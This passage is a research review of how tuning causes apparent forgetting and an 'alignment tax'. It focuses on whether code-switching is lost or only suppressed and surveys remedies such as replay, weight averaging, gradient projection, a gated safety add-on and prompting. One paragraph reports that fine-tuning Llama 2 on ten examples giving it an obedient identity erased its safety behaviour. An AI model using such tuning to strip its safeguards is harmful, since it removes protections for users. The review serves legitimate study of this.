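Even a sudden collapse in a test score may not mean that the model has forgotten anything. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

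To test whether the model still retained the facts, Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained it on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100%, although the retraining couldn't have taught the model the test answers. When they used the same procedure at the end of training on the new people, accuracy still recovered to 96%. They conclude that the model had mostly lost its ability to apply its knowledge to the task, and they call this spurious forgetting.

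Safety training showed a similar pattern. Training Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity cut its score on a safety test from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals then restored the score to about 99%. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) attributes such swings to training that affects only the first few tokens of an answer, an effect that a little more training can undo or repair.

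Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, describe how a new behaviour can hide an old skill without erasing it. Suppose a model can count the a's in a string, and its new task is to count the b's. If every training string has exactly three more b's than a's, the model can count the a's as before and add three, a step they call a wrapper. In their experiments, removing a few weights or neurons, or training briefly on the old task, often restored the old skill. Most of these experiments used small models and artificial tasks, so a skill as loosely defined as code-switching might not follow the same pattern.

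Hidden and damaged knowledge can exist in the same model. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on two groups of invented people, with a separate list of home towns and other details for each group. They then trained it on new people whose details came only from the second list. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned about the new people, and then slowly declined.

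The collapse happened because the new examples pushed all the model's answers towards the second list at once. When Palit and colleagues subtracted this common shift from the model's outputs, the collapse disappeared. The slow decline remained because it came from small changes that affected each fact differently.

OLMo 2 1B's recall of old facts collapsed in a similar way after it was trained on new ones. Removing the largest direction of change from each weight update restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size made no difference. Without this repair, recall recovered only if the new facts were arbitrary. When the new facts concerned real products, whose type gives a clue to the manufacturer, the common shift stayed useful and recall of the old facts did not recover. OLMo was the only pretrained model in the study, and the two sets of new facts also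 differed in other ways.

Tuning on single-language answers might have a similar effect, because every example favours the same language. Favouring that language would remain useful throughout training, so English terms could stay suppressed indefinitely and still be recoverable. Training might also slowly erode terms one by one, until the model no longer contained the information that engineers write "logits" in a Chinese sentence. Nobody has tested either prediction.

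### Testing whether a skill is lost or suppressed

A tester can ask the tuned model for the skill, show it examples or retrain it briefly. These tests make sense only if the base model had the skill to begin with. For the engineer's mixed Chinese and English, the possible results would mean the following:

| Test | Natural mixing returns | It doesn't return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask for English terms where engineers use them | Suppressed, and a user can fix it with one sentence | The model may have misunderstood, so try examples |
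| Show a few mixed answers that use other terms | Suppressed, but a user needs to know what to show | Lost, or the model didn't follow the examples |
| Retrain briefly on mixed answers about other topics | Probably suppressed, but users can't fix it themselves | The best evidence of loss, if the base model succeeds after the same training |

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) measured whether models hold back from giving unwanted advice to someone who wants support. GPT-5 scored 5.91 by default, compared with 8.27 for the older GPT-4.1. A one-sentence instruction to listen and not advise unless asked raised GPT-5's score to 9.32. That instruction couldn't have taught the model a skill it lacked, so the low default score looks like suppression. The paper doesn't claim that training caused the suppression, because only OpenAI could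 test that.

Some tuned models mix languages without being asked. In their study of bilingual reasoning, Li and colleagues found that QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages an average of 7.22 times per problem when it answered maths questions in Chinese. That model can still produce mixed text, though this doesn't show that it would do so naturally in an answer.

Adding examples to a prompt is not always a reliable way to test whether a model has lost an ability. Oh and colleagues added four examples to a prompt that explained which language to reply in. Gemini 3 Pro then replied in English to 98.8% of English questions containing Korean phrases, but Qwen 2.5 did so only 2.7% of the time, far less than with neither the explanation nor the examples. Qwen could use the right language when told to, so it hadn't lost the ability.

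When Oh and colleagues had models choose a reply language before answering, over 92% of the replies were in the chosen language. Most of the models' errors came from choosing the wrong language rather than failing to write in the one they chose. A test of code-switching should also separate choice from execution, by checking whether a model that uses English terms puts them where a bilingual speaker would.

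Two models that score the same on a test can score differently after brief retraining. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, trained one copy of a Qwen model on 579 maths solutions, about eight times each, and another on 4,480 solutions once each. Both then solved about 95% of held-out problems. After one pass of ordinary instruction tuning, the copy trained on repeated solutions fell to 86.0%, while the other stayed at about 95%. A shorter, harsher round of instruction tuning reduced that first copy to 59.3%.

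Sheikh first tried to restore the skill by prompting. Making the model start with a reasoning step didn't restore its accuracy, and adding "Wait" whenever it stopped too early recovered only 41% of the extra loss. By a threshold Sheikh had set in advance, this counted as lost competence. But five updates of reasoning training, on 160 new examples, closed 98% of the gap with the other copy. Twenty updates on chat examples with almost no maths did equally well, so the model had kept its maths and mainly needed to relearn how to reason through a problem. Sheikh had trained small add-on weights and left the original ones unchanged, which may have made recovery easier than after full tuning.

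Researchers could apply this to code-switching by retraining a tuned model on 100 mixed-language answers about databases and then asking it about neural networks. The base model should get the same training, since any model that can write both languages might learn to mix them quickly. If the tuned model caught up within a few updates, tuning had probably suppressed the skill. If it stayed behind, and especially if it put English terms where no engineer would, it had probably lost some of the skill. The training set needs to be small because 10,000 examples, the number in Heredia and colleagues' experiment, might teach the skill from scratch.

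According to the preference-tuning formula, if tuning only lowers the reward for mixing in general, it should not change which of two mixed sentences a model prefers. This could be tested without retraining by running a base model and its tuned version on Sterner and Teufel's pairs of real and altered sentences. If both preferred the real sentence equally often, tuning would have preserved the model's ability to distinguish natural switch points, even if it rarely switched by default. A clear drop after tuning would suggest damage, but tuned models also predict ordinary human text less well, so the test would need single-language pairs for comparison.

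## Can the tax be avoided?

Developers can often shrink the alignment tax on reasoning and knowledge tests, sometimes to almost nothing. OpenAI's beneficial-trait study even found gains in science and coding. But researchers have seldom tested these methods on dialect, specialist terms or mixed language, so their value there is mostly a guess based on how they work.

A remedy also prevents only the losses caused by the stage of training it covers. Most of the experiments started from a model that had already been instruction-tuned. If instruction tuning had stopped the model from using English terms in Chinese, the model would still not use them even after a perfect remedy for later safety tuning.

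### Mixing in ordinary text

OpenAI's remedy for InstructGPT was to keep training the model on ordinary text during reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues call this PPO-ptx, after the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO and the pretraining text. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\bigl[\log\pi(x)\bigr]$$

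The part before the plus sign is the usual RLHF objective, with the instruction-tuned model $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ as the starting point. The part after it increases when the model assigns a higher probability to passages from GPT-3's original training data, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. With $\gamma = 0$, the formula describes the version of InstructGPT that lost a third of its translation score.

The added text reduced the losses on all four tests where scores had fallen. The HellaSwag score rose above GPT-3's, but the scores for SQuAD, DROP and translation stayed somewhat below. Raters liked the answers about as much as before.

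This protects each kind of writing roughly in proportion to its share of the mix. If one passage in 10,000 combines Chinese and English, only one in 10,000 of the added passages gives the model practice at predicting such text. A developer could add more mixed-language text, but OpenAI didn't test this.

Later results with this approach, known as replay, are mixed. In *Disperse-Then-Merge*, Fu, Cai and colleagues (2024) added an equal amount of pretraining text to the instruction tuning of Llama 2 7B, and scores still fell in the later part of training. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) replayed up to four times as much text as they used for RLHF. On two of three benchmarks, this worked less well than averaging the model's weights. Lin and colleagues suggest the replayed sample, about 0.01% of the pretraining data, was too small.

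The choice of text to replay may matter more than the amount. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models on a series of tasks while replaying answers the models had written themselves. In the hardest test, Qwen2.5 7B lost an average of 13.93 points on earlier tasks without replay, 2.29 with a 1% replay budget and 0.65 with a 10% budget. The paper's explanation is that the replayed text matched the model's own way of writing. Quality seems to matter too, because replaying low-scoring answers did worse than ordinary replay.

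Developers can also use replay to preserve particular abilities. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes using the original model to generate examples of skills the developers wanted to keep, such as chat and reasoning. The same technique could produce Chinese answers with English terms, if the original model writes them well.

The closest test on language is a translation study in which Stap and colleagues prevented most of the loss of formal and informal German by making half of the training data single-language news commentary. News commentary probably contains little informal German, so the added text may have worked by preserving the model's ability to copy a style from examples. If so, replay data might protect code-switching even if it contains little of it, at least when the prompt includes examples.

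Another option is to train directly on the wanted behaviour. Training on Oh and colleagues' preference pairs improved the choice of reply language, and SASFT reduced unwanted switches between languages, but neither study checked whether wanted switches became more or less natural.

### Averaging models

Model averaging needs no further training. Lin and colleagues took a model's weights before RLHF, $\theta_0$, and after it, $\theta$, and combined them:

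$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

If a weight was 0.50 before RLHF and 0.70 after it, $\alpha = 0.5$ gives 0.60. Each value of $\alpha$ gives a different model, and plotting the models' reward against their scores on older skills gives a trade-off curve.

Lin and colleagues worked mainly with OpenLLaMA 3B. As RLHF raised the reward, reading and translation scores kept falling, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell. Every remedy they tried reduced these losses but also lowered the reward somewhat. Averaging had a better trade-off curve than nearly all the others. Those included stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, and LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on.

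Averaging may work because two models can use different features for the same task. If one recognises a dog by its shape and the other by its texture, a combination of the two should fail less often. Lin and colleagues prove a version of this for a very simple classifier. In a language model, they expect averaging to help mainly in the early layers, where different tasks need similar representations of words. Averaging only the first third of the layers improved both the reward and the test scores.

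They then gave each third of the model its own $\alpha$. In Zephyr 7B, this raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3%, the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. These gains are small, but they didn't reduce helpfulness. Lin and colleagues say their method reduces the tax without eliminating it.

Anyone using the method should check which weight applies to which model. Lin and colleagues recommend $\alpha = 0.2$, which in their formula keeps only a fifth of the change made by RLHF. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that the setting doesn't hurt alignment, so the paper may have swapped the two weights somewhere.

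Averaging a finished model with an earlier version can't restore much of a behaviour that the earlier version also lacked. In Kou and colleagues' study, OLMo 2 7B had almost stopped replying in African American English by the end of instruction tuning, so averaging that version with the finished model would probably bring back very little dialect. Averaging might help with British spelling, which declined further during preference tuning.

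Disperse-then-merge uses averaging as part of instruction tuning. Fu and colleagues divided 326,154 training examples into four random portions, trained a separate copy of Llama 2 7B on each, and averaged the four copies. Each copy should learn to follow instructions but also pick up quirks of its own portion, and averaging should keep what the copies share and dilute the quirks. Consistent with this, the merged model correctly answered most of the MMLU questions that only one copy had got wrong.

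The merged model beat an ordinarily tuned one on all nine knowledge, reasoning and coding tests. But the ordinarily tuned model also beat the base model on all nine, so there was no tax to remove relative to the base model. Fu and colleagues use "tax" to mean the decline that sets in as tuning continues. Their results for Mistral 7B and Baichuan 2 7B are more relevant, because ordinary tuning lowered eight of those models' 18 scores below the base versions'. The merged models recovered six of the eight.

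This may do little for mixed language. If nearly all the training answers are in a single language, all four copies will learn to answer in a single language, and averaging them will preserve that habit. Splitting the data would be more likely to remove a stylistic quirk that only one copy picked up.

### Protecting chosen abilities

Sun and colleagues' SAVeR² removes the part of a safety update that conflicts with reasoning. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* describes a similar method that can protect any ability for which the developer has examples. Before a training step, the developer calculates the gradient for each protected ability, using 100 to 200 examples of it. The method turns these gradients into perpendicular directions of length 1, which form the columns of a matrix $U$. It then removes from the safety gradient $g$ everything that points along them:

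$$\tilde{g} = g - UU^{\top}g$$

As with SAVeR², what remains still improves safety but should hardly affect the protected abilities. The method recalculates the protected directions every few steps because the gradients change as the model learns.

The paper compares this with other remedies on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, using 10,000 safety examples. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Training | Refusing harmful requests (StrongReject) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | Exam questions (MMLU) |
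| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 44.8 | 64.3 | 3.3 | 73.5 |
| Ordinary safety tuning | 90.5 | 57.3 | 0.8 | 72.0 |
| With averaging | 66.7 | 61.7 | 2.2 | 72.6 |
| With LoRA | 95.5 | 51.4 | 0.7 | 71.5 |
| With 10,000 general examples | 70.4 | 53.4 | 3.5 | 69.9 |
| With gradient projection | 87.4 | 63.0 | 3.6 | 73.2 |

Averaging and general examples both lost much of the added safety. Projection lost 3 points and kept nearly all of the model's ability to follow instructions. It took 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for ordinary safety tuning and 4 hours 5 minutes with the general examples. But accuracy on questions altered to cause mistakes still fell from 77.6% to 69.7%, about as much as with ordinary tuning.

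The most useful result for language is that the examples must match the ability being protected. In a separate experiment with DPO, safety training lowered the SimpleQA score from 3.33 to 1.57. Protecting helpfulness raised it only to 1.94, while protecting truthfulness raised it to 3.17. These are very low scores on a hard test, but the pattern makes sense because the method gets no information about abilities that the examples leave out.

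A developer could therefore try to protect code-switching with 200 easily collected posts by bilingual engineers, using the method to limit how much safety tuning changes the probability of those posts. That might not be enough to preserve code-switching in the model's own writing, because Bondielli and colleagues found that tuning can change a model's answers while hardly affecting how it ranks sentences by probability.

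The method also assumes that a safety update can be separated from the directions that support other skills. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers dispute this, and that one study found safety and capability updates can't be separated linearly.

### Turning safety tuning up and down

Ordinary safety tuning changes the model for every prompt, including a request for a pasta recipe. *CLEAR* (2026) instead puts the safety training in a LoRA add-on and uses a gate to decide how strongly to apply it:

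$$h' = (W + g(x)\,\Delta W)\,h$$

$W$ is the original weights in one part of the model, $\Delta W$ is the safety add-on, and $h$ and $h'$ are that part's input and output. The gate $g(x)$ is a small network that reads the model's internal activity for prompt $x$ and outputs a number from 0 to 1. If it gave 0.02 for the recipe and 0.95 for a request to build a bomb, the model would apply 2% of the add-on to the recipe and 95% to the bomb request. The gate sets this number once, before the answer begins.

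The gate learns from prompts labelled harmful or harmless. Training gives extra weight to harmless prompts that look suspicious and to disguised harmful ones. The add-on learns only from harmful prompts paired with safe answers.

These are the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct, as percentages. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

| Version | Harmful completions | GSM8K | MMLU | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
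| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before safety tuning | 32.3 | 75.1 | 66.8 | 2.8 |
| Ordinary safety tuning | 2.0 | 66.3 | 63.9 | 10.8 |
| LoRA add-on always active | 0.0 | 66.7 | 64.2 | 6.4 |
| CLEAR | 0.5 | 73.5 | 63.6 | 4.8 |

CLEAR made the model almost as safe as the permanently active add-on did, and the model's maths score was about 7 points higher than with either kind of global tuning. Its MMLU score, however, was no higher. The model gives its original answers when the gate is at zero, so the gate must have opened at least partly for some ordinary exam questions.

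The benefit also depends on the model. Gemma 2 2B's maths score still fell from 46.5% to 41.6%, and its refusal rate on safe prompts rose from 4.8% to 9.6%. Qwen2.5 7B's maths score did not change, while its harmful completions fell from 29% to 2%. The gate distinguished harmful from harmless prompts more reliably in the larger Qwen models than in the smaller ones.

In principle, this remedy protects language from safety tuning better than the others, because dialect, specialist terms and code-switching are unchanged when the gate stays shut. But the gate might open for a harmless question because it is in Hinglish or mentions a lethal dose. On the 250 safe XSTest prompts, which contain some alarming words, refusals rose only from 7 to 12, but nobody has reported how the gate responds to mixed-language prompts. Researchers could easily test this by comparing the gate's values for matching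 English, Hindi and Hinglish requests, without generating any answers.

### Training on the model's own answers

In on-policy training, which includes most reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers it has just written instead of imitating somebody else's. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, used both methods to teach Qwen2.5 3B Instruct maths, chemistry and software tool use. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare ones that had learned a new task equally well.

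Scores on six older tests, including MMLU and HumanEval, barely changed as the model learned a new task through reinforcement learning, but they fell substantially with supervised tuning, especially when the new task was maths.

The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from their original probabilities:

$$\text{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_z \pi_0(z)\log\frac{\pi_0(z)}{\pi(z)}$$

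As before, $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ are the probabilities before and after training. The distance is large when the trained model seldom gives answers that the original often gave. Suppose a model writes mixed Chinese-English answers 30% of the time and all-Chinese answers otherwise. If training reduces the mixed share to 25%, the distance is about 0.006, but if the share falls to 5%, the distance is about 0.32. In the language models, this distance accounted for about 71% of the variation in forgetting.

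The advantage seems to come from training on answers close to the model's own, rather than from reinforcement learning itself. Shenfeld and colleagues also trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones, accepting any even digit as a label for an even number. Supervised tuning normally caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning here too, but it caused less when they chose the correct labels closest to the network's original answers. Similarly, Xie and colleagues reduced the safety tax by having a model rewrite its safety examples in its own words.

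On-policy training could help preserve code-switching if the reward doesn't depend on which language an answer uses. Suppose a model gives correct mixed answers 20% of the time, correct all-Chinese answers 40% of the time and wrong answers the rest of the time. If training kept only the correct answers, a third of them would be mixed. Supervised tuning on a Chinese textbook would push the mixed share towards zero. But if the reward model gave mixed answers lower scores, on-policy training would suppress them as well.

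Shenfeld and colleagues rewarded only success at the task, while InstructGPT's reward model scored everything raters cared about, including style. This difference may be why their result seems to conflict with InstructGPT, which lost more on reading and translation from reinforcement learning than from instruction tuning.

Work from 2026 broadly supports the benefit of on-policy training:

- *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) used the same Qwen model on science questions. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's internal circuits than supervised tuning, but taught the new task more slowly. The paper also questions whether the change in output probabilities fully predicts forgetting.
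- *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) trained a model on coding problems. An on-policy method preserved instruction following, chat and general knowledge better than supervised tuning on successful answers from the model's own "self-teacher".
- *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) cautions that such comparisons depend on the target answers as well as the training method.

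All of this evidence concerns general skills, and Shenfeld and colleagues don't know whether their finding holds for the largest models. Since forgetting depends on the answers used in training, a developer who has to use supervised tuning could have the model draft the answers, then train it on the correct ones without translating their English terms.

### Asking for the style

A user can't retrain a commercial model but can ask it to write differently. Prompting can restore only abilities that tuning has suppressed, but these seem to include many of the abilities at issue. OLMo 2 7B used far more African American English when simply asked to, and GPT-5.2 mixed Korean or Spanish with English naturally when told which language's grammar to keep.

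A request to "mix Chinese and English" is likely to produce too much switching, as happened when GPT-6.1 Sol played a Korean learner of English. An engineer would probably do better with "Answer in Chinese, but keep technical terms in English where engineers normally would." A company that serves engineers could put this request in its system prompt, so that users don't need to know to ask for it.

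Prompts can also backfire, as they did when Oh and colleagues explained the reply-language rule to open models and when GPT-3.5 was prompted to imitate users' dialects. Nobody has yet measured how much a prompt can reduce the difference between a base model and its tuned version in code-switching or professional writing.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, offer something closer to a dial. They add one layer at the bottom of an instruction-tuned model and apply preference tuning only to that layer. For each new token, the model calculates one set of scores with the layer and another without it, then combines them:

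$$\text{scores} = \lambda\,s_{\text{with}} + (1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{without}}$$

At $\lambda = 0$, the user gets the model from before preference tuning, and at $\lambda = 1$ the fully tuned model. Values above 1 exaggerate the effect of the tuning. Applying $\lambda$ is approximately the same as dividing $\beta$ by $\lambda$ in the preference-tuning formula. If tuning had cut mixed answers from 30% to 5.5%, as in the example with $\beta = 0.5$, setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 would raise them to about 13.6%.

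The results for Qwen2.5 7B show how much else the dial changes:

| Setting of $\lambda$ | Chat quality (Arena-Hard win rate) | School maths (GSM8K) | Chinese exam questions (CMMLU) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8.3 | 82.2 | 81.8 |
| 0.5 | 30.5 | 77.8 | 81.5 |
| 1 | 45.1 | 72.7 | 81.3 |
| 2 | 50.3 | 65.5 | 80.5 |

Stronger tuning made this model better at chat and worse at maths. Llama 3.1 8B's maths score, however, rose from 57.0% at strength 0 to 60.7% at strength 1, then fell to 54.7% at strength 2, so the best setting depends on the model as well as the task. The Chinese scores hardly changed, but they measure knowledge rather than writing, so they can't show whether changing the tuning strength would affect the use of English terms.

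The dial has practical drawbacks too. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, a 2025 follow-up by Zhu, Xie and colleagues, reports that calculating both sets of scores slows the model down and uses more memory. The dial also can't undo instruction tuning, because its zero setting is already an instruction-tuned model. It turns all of the preference tuning up or down together, so an engineer who lowered it to get more English terms would also get a worse assistant. A one-sentence request for those terms leaves the rest of the tuning in place.
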